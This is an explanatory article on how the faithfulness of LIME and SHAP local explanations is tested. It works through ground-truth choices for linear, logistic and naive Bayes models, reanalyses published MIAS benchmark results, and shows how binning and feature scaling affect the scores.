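# Testing whether local linear explanations are faithful to the model: ground truth, metrics and their limits

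## What local linear explanations claim about a model

A local linear explanation is a list of numbers, one for each input feature, that accounts for a single prediction of a machine-learning model as though the model were a weighted sum. The features may be columns of a table (age, income, blood pressure), words in a text or patches of an image. The two most widely used methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Both work on black-box models, which a user can query for predictions but whose reasons nobody can see directly. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the model's behaviour, a property many papers call fidelity. Researchers have devised many tests for faithfulness, and the tests can disagree, partly because the numbers in an explanation can mean several different things.

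### Why a single prediction may need explaining

A doctor deciding whether to act on a model's prediction for a particular patient needs to know more than the model's average accuracy. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) imagine a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, each with a weight. The doctor can compare this list with medical knowledge of flu to decide whether to accept the prediction.

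Explanations can also show that a model scores well for bad reasons. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on unseen posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection, which was not visible from its accuracy alone.

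US law requires a lender that refuses credit to send the applicant the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rule, those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) treats this as a legal demand for faithfulness. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on how the duty applies to complex algorithms, but the duty remains in force.

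### How LIME works

A model too complicated to describe as a whole may still be close to linear in a small region. LIME relies on this by fitting a simple linear model, the surrogate, to imitate the black-box model f around one input x. It presents the surrogate's weights as the explanation. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021) describes the procedure for tabular data. The sample size and the number of features to keep are the defaults in the LIME documentation.

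1. Sample a neighbourhood. LIME makes 5,000 artificial inputs by adding random noise to x. Features that vary more in the training data get more noise.
2. Query the model. The black-box model gives an output f(z) for every artificial input z.
3. Weight by distance. Each z gets the weight π(z) = exp(−d(x, z)² / γ²), where d is its distance from x. The kernel width γ is 0.75 times the square root of F, the number of features. With three features γ² is about 1.69, so an artificial input at distance 1 has weight 0.55 and one at distance 3 has weight 0.005.
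4. Fit a ridge regression. LIME looks for the linear function g(z) = w0 + w1·z1 + … + wF·zF that makes the weighted squared error, Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², as small as possible. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights.
5. Keep K features. The user sets K, which is ten by default, and LIME drops the rest. In practice LIME chooses the K features before it fits the final regression.

The weight w of a feature is its coefficient, the rate at which the surrogate's output changes with that feature. The penalty in step 4 hardly affects it. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) points out that ridge regression and plain least squares give virtually the same surrogate with thousands of samples and an ordinary kernel width. Random sampling matters more, because two runs on the same input give somewhat different coefficients. But the paper proves that the coefficients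 settle around fixed values as the sample grows.

For tabular data, the LIME software's default is instead to cut each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles and draw artificial inputs from all four bins with equal probability, wherever x lies. For each feature, the surrogate uses only whether the artificial input falls in the same bin as x. The user might learn that "feature 3 between 1.5 and 7.8" counts towards the prediction, which is easier to understand than a slope. If the user turns binning off, LIME centres the samples on the average of the data rather than on x, unless the user also turns on `sample_around_instance`.

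### How SHAP works

SHAP borrows its arithmetic from game theory. Several players earn a sum together, and the Shapley value, which dates from 1953, is a rule for dividing that sum among them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the sum. Write v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are known. The share of feature i is then

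φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (F − |S| − 1)! / F! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the features already in S. The first is a weight with a simple meaning, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, spell out: if the features arrive one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three features, feature 1 may come first (probability 1/3), just after feature 2 (1/6), just after feature 3 (1/6) or last (1/3). Its Shapley value is the average change in output on its arrival.

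Lundberg and Lee proved that only these shares meet three conditions together. The shares and the starting value must add up to the output. A missing feature must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same in every combination of the other features, that feature's share must not fall. LIME's usual weighting does not guarantee the first or third condition.

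Most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing, so to apply the formula, SHAP replaces each absent feature with a stand-in value called its baseline. According to the SHAP documentation, the general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, takes baselines from a background dataset that the user supplies. It substitutes the background values for the absent features, runs the model and averages the outputs. An absent feature is therefore set to zero if the background is a single row of zeros, or to past customers' values if the background is a sample of those customers. The shares for one input add up to the model's output for that input minus its average output on the background.

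The other difficulty is that the number of sets doubles with each extra feature. By default, Kernel SHAP evaluates at most 2F + 2,048 sets, where F is the number of features. That is enough for all 2,048 sets of eleven features. Twelve features have 4,096 sets and a limit of 2,072, and twenty have more than a million sets and a limit of 2,088. With more than eleven features, Kernel SHAP therefore samples some of the sets and estimates the shares from those.

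Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values with a weighted linear regression, much like LIME's, but the regression's inputs mark each feature as present or absent. The weight of a set S is (F − 1) / [C(F, |S|) · |S| · (F − |S|)], where F is the number of features and C(F, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set of one feature has weight 0.1 and a set of five has weight 0.0014. LIME gives more weight to samples close to x, whereas SHAP gives a nearly empty set, which keeps almost nothing of x, the same weight as a nearly full one. Since version 0.47, the SHAP software has also kept only ten features by default.

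Amparore and colleagues divide each of SHAP's shares by the distance between the feature's value and its background value. This turns the SHAP explanation into a linear model of the same form as LIME's, with one weight per feature and a constant.

### Two notions of importance

LIME coefficients and SHAP values look similar but mean different things. A credit model whose only feature is annual income might give one point per $1,000, up to 50 points. An applicant who earns $80,000 then scores 50. If LIME fits its surrogate to artificial applicants who earn between $70,000 and $90,000, they all score 50, so the coefficient of income is zero. If SHAP uses four background applicants who earn $15,000, $30,000, $45,000 and $90,000, they score 15, 30, 45 and 50. Their average is 35, so SHAP assigns income 50 − 35 = 15 points.

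Both numbers are correct. A small change in income would not change this applicant's score, but the applicant's income is the reason the score is above the background average. Amparore and colleagues describe LIME as measuring local importance, the change in output as a feature varies around x, and SHAP as measuring the effect of moving from the background to x. They conclude that the two explanations are not directly comparable.

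That contrast fits LIME as originally described better than it fits the software's default behavior. We can see this in the credit model by placing one background applicant in each quarter of the income range and assuming that the artificial applicants in each quarter have the same average score as the background applicant there. The default surrogate then compares 50, the score in the top quarter, with 30, the average of the other three. It gives income a coefficient of 20, which is much closer to SHAP's 15 than to the zero of the truly local fit.

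This is not limited to models with one feature. Garreau and von Luxburg derived that, with a very wide kernel and four bins per feature, default LIME gives each feature a coefficient equal to 4/3 of the gap between the model's average output when that feature is in x's bin and its average output overall. The default kernel is fairly wide. Under their weighting formula and the documented width, an artificial input that misses x's bin on every feature still has weight exp(−8/9), or about 0.41. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) observes that binning before sampling makes the neighbourhood more global than local and that the distance weights counterbalance this, but they do so only modestly if even the farthest inputs have weight 0.41. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes that binning also removes the obvious link between LIME's coefficients and the model's gradient (its slope at x). Anyone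 testing LIME for "sensitivity near the input" should therefore check which version produced the coefficients.

### A model to compute by hand

Take a linear model with three features:

f = 2·x1 − x2 + 3·x3

The averages of the features in the data are 0, 0 and 0.9. The input to explain is x1 = 0.5, x2 = 2.5 and x3 = 1, and the model's output for it is

2 × 0.5 − 2.5 + 3 × 1 = 1 − 2.5 + 3 = 1.5

For a linear model, the average output equals the output at the average input, which here is 2 × 0 − 0 + 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. The model's output for this input is therefore 1.2 below average.

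This model is transparent because its formula shows what each feature does. Nothing has to be estimated, so it is a fair case for asking what a correct explanation of the output 1.5 would be.

### Faithfulness and its neighbours

Discussions of explanation quality often run faithfulness together with accuracy about the world, with plausibility and with usefulness.

A faithful explanation can describe a model that is wrong about the world. The newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting", so a faithful explanation has to show that, even though the word is a poor reason for the classification. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) showed that whether SHAP reflects the model or the data can depend on how absent features are filled in. One version, which is truer to the model, fills them in from the background without regard to the known features. The other,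 which is truer to the data, uses values that are likely given the known features, so correlated features share credit, including features the model never uses.

In a 2020 experiment on loan data, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default, then reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to their averages. Rankings from the first version lowered the predicted log-odds of default (the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment) much faster. They also simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, using real measurements from leukaemia patients, and fitted a sparse linear model to it. Here the second version found more of the 40 true genes. The tasks differ because a loan applicant wants to know about the model, while a biologist wants to know about the genes. Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey keeps both versions and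 treats the choice between them as part of what an attribution means. The two versions agree only when the features are independent of one another.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing it with faithfulness is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of an explanation. They also rule out human labels of the right answer, because an explanation should account for a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

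An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the hypothetical example of a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, so their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

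Faithfulness does not guarantee usefulness either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues gave 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, explanations from eight variants of the Shapley value and collected 3,735 case reviews. No variant made decisions more accurate than showing no explanation, though explanations consistently made participants more confident. Standard faithfulness scores poorly predicted how clear people found an explanation or how confident they felt. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Jesus and colleagues that people with LIME or SHAP explanations were less accurate than people with the raw data alone. These results are less encouraging than the 2016 newsgroup example, which suggests that people judge a model better when they see the reasons for its predictions.

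Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 participants to predict the decisions of a simulated classifier from highlighted stretches of a time series. Because they had built the classifier, they could set the overlap between the highlights and the stretch that determined the decision at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted less well at 70% and 55% than at 100%. They did no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. These results suggest that large errors in an explanation hurt understanding, but small gains on a faithfulness score may not help users.

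### The missing ground truth

Researchers test a classifier by comparing its outputs with known labels. To test an explanation in a similar way, they would need a ground truth of reference importances to score it against, but nobody has these for a black-box model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it, they would not need the explanation. Similarly, Lundberg and Lee call a simple model its own best explanation, so explanations from LIME and SHAP are easy to check only when they are not needed.

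Shanklin and colleagues add a second difficulty, which would remain even with full access to the model. A list of numbers can be interpreted in several ways. One reader may take it as a forecast of how the output will move when each feature changes, another as a ranking, and a third as a shortlist of the features that mattered. The list can be right under one interpretation and wrong under another, so a tester has to choose an interpretation before measuring anything.

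Researchers work around the lack of ground truth in four ways. First, they can run the explanation method on a transparent model, whose true importances can be read directly. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) takes these from logistic regression and naive Bayes and correlates them with the output of LIME and SHAP. Even a linear formula, however, allows several definitions of true importance: the coefficient, the contribution (weight times value) and the centred contribution (weight times distance from the average). Second, researchers can build synthetic data in which they decide which features determine the label, train a black-box model on it and check whether the explanation finds those features. Baer and colleagues warn that this assumes an accurate model has learned the intended features, which high accuracy alone does not guarantee. Third, researchers can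 measure surrogate fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's and does not require true importances. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed this for LIME, and Amparore and colleagues use it in their testing framework, LEAF. Fourth, researchers can change the input and observe the output, reasoning that a change to an important feature should change the prediction. For example, the Faithfulness Estimate in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) perturbs features, compares the resulting changes in prediction with the explanation's numbers and gives a score between −1 and 1.

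## Ground truth taken from transparent models

To test an explanation method on a transparent model, researchers train the model, give the method access to the model's predictions but not its formula, and compare the explanation with the formula. LIME and Kernel SHAP use only a model's outputs, so they handle a transparent model the same way as a black box. A catalogue of explanation tests from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists linear regressions, additive models, decision trees and small neural networks with hand-set parameters among the models used this way.

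### Recovering the features a model uses

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a test of this kind in the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. They took 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs, and trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They restricted both kinds of model to at most ten words per prediction, so they knew which words the model had used for each of the 400 held-out reviews in each dataset. They let each explanation list ten words and measured recall, the share of the words used by the model that appeared in the explanation. LIME's average recall was above 90% for both kinds of model on both datasets.

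One rival method removed words one at a time, starting with the most influential, until the prediction changed. In the 2016 results, it performed about as well as the other main rival on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees because, according to Ribeiro and colleagues, changing a single feature often has no effect on a tree's prediction. LIME removes many words at once in random combinations, so it can detect words that matter only together.

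The test is lenient, however, because an explanation can list ten words when the prediction depends on at most ten. If a prediction depends on four words, an explanation that lists those four and six irrelevant ones has 100% recall. Measuring precision as well would penalize the six irrelevant words. Recall also ignores the order of the words, the sizes of their weights and whether each word counts for or against the prediction. Other tests in the DFKI catalogue, including one by Velmurugan and colleagues on decision trees, score explanations by accuracy, precision or recall.

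The path to a decision tree's prediction shows which features the tree used but not how much each one mattered, so the obvious thing to check is the list of used features. A linear model allows a stricter test because it gives a number for every feature, although it gives more than one such number for each.

### Three candidates for the truth in a linear model

The running example is the model f = 2·x1 − x2 + 3·x3. The features average 0, 0 and 0.9, and the input is x1 = 0.5, x2 = 2.5, x3 = 1. A tester could score an explanation of this prediction against any of three sets of numbers.

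| Candidate truth | x1 | x2 | x3 | Order by absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, w | 2 | −1 | 3 | x3, x1, x2 |
| Contribution, w·x | 1 | −2.5 | 3 | x3, x2, x1 |
| Centred contribution, w·(x − mean) | 1 | −2.5 | 0.3 | x2, x1, x3 |

All three come straight from the formula, but they give different rankings of the features. The coefficients show how fast the output would change with each feature. The contributions are the terms the model adds to get the output, 1.5. The centred contributions compare each feature with its average, and they sum to −1.2, the gap between this output and the average output of 2.7. The third feature has the largest coefficient and the largest contribution, but its value is so close to average that its centred contribution is small.

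SHAP estimates the centred contributions if its background is a sample of the data. When feature i is added to a set of known features in a linear model, its value replaces the background values and changes the output by w·(x − mean) on average. The other terms cancel, so this change doesn't depend on the order in which features are added. The Shapley value is the average of these identical changes, so it also equals w·(x − mean). Lundberg and Lee state this result as a corollary.

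An exact SHAP explanation of the example is therefore (1, −2.5, 0.3). Testers often compare explanations by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For three features without ties, it equals 1 − Σd²/4, where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. The explanation's ranks differ from those of the contributions by 1, 1 and 2, so the correlation is 1 − 6/4 = −0.5. They differ from those of the coefficients by 0, 2 and 2, so the correlation is 1 − 8/4 = −1. The explanation is exact by SHAP's definition, yet it gets a poor score if the contributions are taken as the ground truth and the worst possible score if the coefficients are.

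Researchers have used different quantities as ground truth. OpenXAI, a benchmark from 2022, scores explanations of logistic regression against the model's coefficients. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* uses each feature's contribution to the prediction. Its 2023 successor objects that coefficients are the same for every input, so they describe the whole model and cannot serve as the truth about one prediction. This objection is good if the explanation is meant to show what produced the output, but weaker if it is meant to show how the output would respond to a small change, because a linear model responds the same way everywhere.

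The case for contributions in the 2021 preprint is that they are the only decomposition the model uses to produce its output. That decomposition depends on how the model is written. Suppose the third feature in the example is recorded after subtracting 0.9. The formula becomes 2·x1 − x2 + 3·x3′ + 2.7, every prediction stays the same, and the third contribution falls from 3 to 0.3. For the same reason, a model that uses temperature has different contributions in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Coefficients have a similar weakness because they change with the unit of measurement. Centred contributions stay the same when the zero point or the unit changes, but they depend on which average the tester subtracts.

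SHAP would also give the contributions if its background were a single row of zeros. Contributions and centred contributions therefore differ because they use different baselines. Sarpong and Commey argue in their 2026 survey that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind, and that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed until those assumptions are specified.

Ribeiro and colleagues could largely avoid this problem because they worked with text. If a feature is 1 when a word is present and 0 when it is absent, a present word's coefficient equals its contribution, and deleting the word sets the feature to zero. Features such as age and blood pressure have no value that naturally represents absence.

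Correlation between features can also make the ground truth ambiguous. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) points out that even a purely additive model has no unique additive explanation when its components are correlated. For instance, if x1 and x2 were always equal, 2·x1 − x2 and x1 would give the same output for every real input. A tester who takes the ground truth from the formula is choosing the model as written over such equivalents, which is reasonable when testing faithfulness to the model.

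### Model-Intrinsic Additive Scores

Rahnama's *Evaluating Local Explanations with MIAS* summarises a large test of this kind that Rahnama and colleagues published in 2023. They write a model's output as a sum with one term per feature and take each term as that feature's true importance. They call this ground truth the Model-Intrinsic Additive Score (MIAS).

The output of a linear regression is w0 + w1·x1 + … + wF·xF, where F is the number of features. The score of feature j is its contribution to this sum, wj·xj.

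Logistic regression puts the same weighted sum through a curve that turns it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w0 + w1·x1 + … + wF·xF)))

The probability is not a sum of separate terms, but its log-odds are:

log(P / (1 − P)) = w0 + w1·x1 + … + wF·xF

The score is again wj·xj. To make the comparison fair, Rahnama and colleagues had LIME and SHAP explain the log-odds rather than the probability. The 2021 preprint gives an example with two binary features, each with a weight of 0.422, and an intercept of 0.69. For the input (1, 0), the contributions are 0.422 and 0, so the second feature gets no importance.

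Gaussian naive Bayes is a classifier that describes each feature, within each class, by a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². It treats the features as independent within a class. Its log-odds in favour of class c are a constant, which reflects how common the classes are, plus one term per feature:

score of feature j = log [ N(xj; μc, σc²) / N(xj; μo, σo²) ]

Here N is the normal density, and the subscripts c and o stand for class c and the other class. Each mean and variance is for feature j. When the two variances are equal, the score simplifies to [(xj − μo)² − (xj − μc)²] / (2σ²), so it is large when xj is near the mean of class c and far from the mean of the other class.

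In the preprint's example, the first feature has class means of −2 and 2 and a variance of 0.67 in both classes. At a value of −2, its score in favour of the first class is (16 − 0)/1.33 = 12. The second feature has class means of −1.33 and 1.33 and a variance of 0.22 in both classes. At a value of −1, its score is (5.44 − 0.11)/0.44, which is also 12. The classes are equally common, so the log-odds are the sum of the two scores, 24. The two features count equally, even though the first feature's value equals its mean in the first class and the second's does not.

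The test then computes Spearman's rank correlation between the absolute values of the MIAS scores and those of the explanation's numbers. The average correlation over all test inputs is the method's accuracy on that dataset.

### Results on 40 datasets

Rahnama and colleagues applied the test to 40 public tabular datasets, some for regression and some for classification. They standardised each numerical feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They one-hot encoded each categorical feature, giving every category its own column with 1 if the input belongs to it and 0 otherwise. LIME and Kernel SHAP each drew 5,000 samples per explanation. A third method, Local Permutation Importance (LPI), replaces one feature's value with the values from other rows and averages the change in output.

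In 2023, Rahnama and colleagues tested explanations of linear regression models, looking for an average correlation of about 0.7 and no lower than 0.5. LIME and SHAP both met this standard on every regression dataset. SHAP had the highest average overall, but a significance test found a reliable difference only between SHAP and LPI.

The classification results were much worse. In 2023 all three methods averaged above 0.7 for both classifiers on three datasets, Banknote, Iris and Pima Indians, but accuracy was very low on about a dozen others, including Adult, Heart Disease and Titanic. On Audit, the best averages were 0.075 for logistic regression, from LIME, and 0.061 for naive Bayes, from SHAP. Across all datasets, LIME had the highest average for logistic regression and SHAP had the highest for naive Bayes, but the 2023 significance test found no reliable difference between the methods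 for either classifier. Rahnama and colleagues concluded that LIME and SHAP cannot be trusted for high-stakes classification in their current state.

They take the Audit result to mean that even the best explanations failed to find the right ranking for 10% of inputs. But an average correlation of 0.075 does not show this, because it could come from rankings that are all close to random or from a mixture of very good and very bad ones. Accuracy did vary widely within datasets in 2023, with LIME's accuracy on Adult ranging from the lowest possible value to the highest. Rahnama and colleagues therefore suggest that explanation methods need a way to withhold an explanation when it is likely to be poor.

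The 2023 study offers several reasons for the failures, including categorical features. The accuracy of all three methods fell steadily, for both classifiers, as the number of categorical features in the real datasets rose. Another experiment used synthetic data with 40 numerical features and converted more and more of them into categorical ones. Accuracy fell for every method on linear regression, slightly for LIME and SHAP on logistic regression, and for SHAP on naive Bayes. Correlated features were associated with higher accuracy for LIME and SHAP on both classifiers, although earlier work had blamed them for poor explanations.

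Another suggested reason is poor predictive performance, which might explain the low scores for logistic regression on HR and Titanic. The 2023 evidence for this is mixed. On the real datasets, when the model predicted better, explanations were more accurate for naive Bayes but less accurate for logistic regression. It is also unclear why performance should matter, since the ground truth comes from the model's formula, which is just as easy to read when the model predicts badly.

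Rahnama and colleagues also suggest that LIME and SHAP fail because they fit linear regressions to predicted probabilities and because the classifiers have more complex decision boundaries than linear regression. Neither reason applies to their logistic regression experiment, where LIME and SHAP received the log-odds. Log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, like the output of a linear regression. Both methods handle the two kinds of output in the same way, so the difference between passing and failing must come from the data, the ground truth or the way the experiment was run.

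### How much the choice of truth could explain

MIAS uses contributions, whereas SHAP with a sample as its background estimates centred contributions. The analysis below covers how far this mismatch could explain the failures. It uses the published formulas and results, but none of the papers makes this argument.

For a standardised numerical feature there is no mismatch in a linear or logistic regression. Its average is zero, so its contribution and centred contribution are equal. One-hot columns, however, keep their averages. Take a logistic regression with one standardised feature of weight 1 and a categorical feature whose three columns, A, B and C, have weights 0.5, 2 and −1. In the background data, 60% of rows belong to A, 30% to B and 10% to C. For an input in category A with a numerical value of 0.4, the two sets of numbers are:

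| | Numerical | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIAS, w·x | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact SHAP, w·(x − mean) | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.1 |

SHAP gives column B the most importance because the column contributes 0.6 for an average row and nothing for this input. MIAS gives column B zero because 2 × 0 is zero. The rank correlation between the two is about −0.1, even though the SHAP values are correct. Every categorical feature adds columns like this, because an input has zeros for every category but its own. An exact explanation would therefore tend to score lower as the number of categorical features grows, which is the pattern Rahnama and colleagues found.

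The preprint's example with two binary features raises the same issue. If each feature is 1 in half of the background rows, exact SHAP assigns the two features shares of 0.211 and −0.211 for the input (1, 0). MIAS treats the second feature as irrelevant, but a user asking why the score is not higher would need to know about it.

In naive Bayes the mismatch affects numerical features too. For an additive model, SHAP subtracts from each term that term's average over the background, and standardising a feature does not make this average zero. Suppose a feature has mean 0 in both classes and a standard deviation of 1 in class c and 2 in the other. Its MIAS score is 0.69 − 0.375·x², which is zero at x = 1.36 because the two classes are equally likely to produce that value. If half of the background comes from each class, the average score is −0.24. SHAP therefore gives the feature a share of 0.24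 at x = 1.36, because it measures how far the evidence for class c exceeds its average, while MIAS measures the evidence itself.

#### LIME's bins

LIME's coefficients might seem closer to the first candidate truth, the coefficients of the model, but the default binning changes what they measure. Garreau and von Luxburg derived what happens when the model is linear. With enough samples, and ignoring the small ridge penalty, the coefficient that LIME reports for a feature is

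w × (mean of x's bin − average of the means of the other three bins)

For a linear model, the kernel width has no effect, so the factor of 4/3 that default LIME has with a very wide kernel applies at any width. Default LIME therefore gives 4/3 of the centred contribution, with the mean of x's bin in place of x.

To compute it for the running example, suppose that the data are spread evenly from −2 to 2 for x1, from −4 to 4 for x2 and from 0.5 to 1.3 for x3. The input then lies in the third, fourth and third bins, whose means are 0.5, 3 and 1. LIME gives

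- x1: 2 × (0.5 + 0.17) = 1.33
- x2: −1 × (3 + 1) = −4
- x3: 3 × (1 − 0.87) = 0.4

LIME ranks the features in the same order as SHAP, so it also scores −0.5 against the contributions and −1 against the coefficients. When numerical features are standardised, their contributions equal their centred contributions and this penalty disappears. LIME and MIAS can still disagree on one-hot columns. If LIME treats such a column as having two values, the same reasoning gives category B in the earlier example a coefficient of 2 × (0 − 1) = −2, whereas MIAS gives zero.

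Binning also causes errors whichever of the three truths is used. Garreau and von Luxburg show that default LIME gives the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, to any two inputs that share all their bins. The input (0.02, 2.5, 1.09) shares its bins with the running example and so gets the same coefficients, which rank x1 above x3. Its centred contributions, the truth most favourable to LIME, are 0.04, −2.5 and 0.57, which rank x3 far above x1, so LIME's order is wrong for this input.

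Other apparent errors depend on the standard used. In a 2020 experiment, Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model with ten features for an input near the middle of evenly spread data. With four bins, the explanation's coefficients were clearly different from zero. With five, they nearly all vanished, because the input fell in the middle bin of every feature. Garreau and von Luxburg object that changing the number of bins should not erase meaningful features. The five-bin explanation is badly wrong when compared with the model's coefficients. But a feature close to its average has a centred contribution close to zero, so the five-bin explanation is better than the four-bin one by that standard.

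#### What changing the scale reveals

The 2021 preprint covers 20 classification datasets and repeats the test with the features scaled in three ways. Besides standardisation, it uses min-max scaling, which makes the smallest value 0 and the largest 1, and robust scaling, which subtracts the median instead of the average. These changes had little effect on the models' test accuracy in 2021 but a large effect on the scores of explanations of logistic regression. The average rank correlations were:

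| Scaling | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Min-max | 0.150 | 0.397 | 0.165 |
| Robust | 0.315 | 0.618 | 0.303 |

On the Spambase dataset, the choice of feature scaling can decide whether LIME or SHAP scores better, even when the type of model stays the same. With standardised features in 2021, LIME scored 0.606 and SHAP 0.244. With min-max scaling, the logistic regression had the same test accuracy, 92.1%, but LIME scored −0.141 and SHAP 0.883.

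Moving a feature's zero point changes its contribution but not its centred contribution. Standardisation makes the two equal for numerical features. LIME's coefficients approximate centred contributions, so it makes sense that its average is highest under standardisation.

SHAP did best in 2021 when the zero point was the median, scoring 0.985 on Pima Indians, 0.977 on Breast Cancer and 0.967 on Spambase. A background consisting of a single row of medians would explain this, because SHAP would then estimate w·(x − median). It would also explain the good min-max result on Spambase, where most features are word frequencies whose median and minimum are both zero. The preprint gives SHAP's sample size but not its background, so this is an inference. With a background of medians, most one-hot columns would have a baseline of zero and match MIAS, and the mismatch under standardisation would come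 from skewed numerical features instead.

The preprint does not explain why scaling has a strong effect for logistic regression but not for naive Bayes, where SHAP's 2021 average stayed between 0.401 and 0.414. The reason may be that scaling changes the ground truth for logistic regression but not for naive Bayes. In the naive Bayes score, shifting or stretching a feature changes its density in both classes by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

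#### What the mismatch leaves unexplained

Sampling error is an unlikely cause of SHAP's low scores. According to the RDocumentation page for an R package that implements Kernel SHAP, the method gives the same results as an exact calculation for additive models, provided that the background is the full training data. This fits the 2023 finding that SHAP's accuracy on linear regression did not change with the number of samples. But for the classifiers in the same study, accuracy rose up to 5,000 samples and then dropped sharply at 7,000 on two datasets, Donors and Loan. The log-odds of both classifiers are additive, so SHAP should have been just as stable for them.

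Rounding is one possible cause. When the log-odds exceed about 37, a computer working in double precision rounds the probability to exactly 1. Log-odds computed from that probability are infinite or capped, so the function that SHAP receives is no longer additive. The log-odds are already 24 in the preprint's small naive Bayes example. In 2021 logistic regression had a test accuracy of 100% on both Donors and Loan, which makes extreme probabilities more likely.

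LPI gives a stronger reason to be cautious about the experiments. For a linear function, replacing a feature's value x with each of its values in the training data changes the output by w·(mean − x) on average. This is the centred contribution with its sign reversed, and the test ignores signs. On standardised data with no categorical features, LPI should therefore match the ground truth almost exactly and score about 1 for logistic regression. Its reported averages in 2021 were 0.593 on Pima Indians and 0.778 on Banknote, neither of which has categorical features. Some step of the experiment appears to have differed from its description, because neither the choice of ground truth nor a flaw in LPI can explain this gap.

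The Audit scores also changed a lot between the two versions of the study. With standardised features, LIME and SHAP scored 0.515 and 0.511 for logistic regression in 2021, but the best score in 2023 was 0.075. The later version searched more widely for model settings and explained the predicted class rather than a fixed one. For logistic regression with two classes, the second change only reverses signs. Because a score can fall this far on the same dataset and type of model, it is weak evidence about LIME or SHAP in general.

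The choice of ground truth can therefore explain some of the failures, particularly on datasets with many categories, but the published results do not show how many. Scoring the same explanations against centred contributions, computed from the same background data that SHAP used, would test this directly. Any remaining error would come from the explanation methods or the experiment.

### From simple models to complex ones

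A test on a transparent model is useful only if researchers can learn something from it about models that nobody can read. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* argues that a method that fails on a simple model is very unlikely to be accurate on a complex one, although a method that succeeds on a simple model may still fail on a complex one. The test is therefore a sanity check that lets researchers reject bad methods before running more expensive studies with people. Garreau and von Luxburg make a similar argument when they ask how anyone could trust a method with a deep neural network if it cannot explain a linear model.

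Success on a linear model is limited evidence that an explanation method will be faithful to other models, because a linear test leaves out the conditions that make local explanation difficult. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so a surrogate fitted to raw feature values finds the right coefficients even if LIME uses a badly chosen neighbourhood. Each feature also has the same effect on the output regardless of the order in which features are added, so SHAP's averaging over those orders makes no difference. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the model's own, but they also found that LIME produces misleading artefacts on models built from decision trees.

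*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) extends the test to symbolic expressions, neural networks and additive models with curved terms. These models are more complicated, but the correct explanations can still be derived from their structure. The results suggest that every method tested, including LIME and SHAP, eventually fails.

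The argument from failure is more persuasive, but it holds only if the method has failed at its own task. SHAP scores −0.5 on the running example because it correctly computes a different quantity from the one being tested, so the low score is no reason to distrust SHAP on a neural network.

A real error on a linear model may not carry over to other models. Default LIME misranks features in a linear model because it gives the same explanation to all inputs in the same bins, although the features' centred contributions vary within those bins. A model that adds up points for each feature above its median is not linear, but its output is constant within every set of bins. If a quarter of the data falls in each bin, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for additive functions gives each feature exactly 4/3 of its centred contribution, so default LIME would rank this model's features perfectly.

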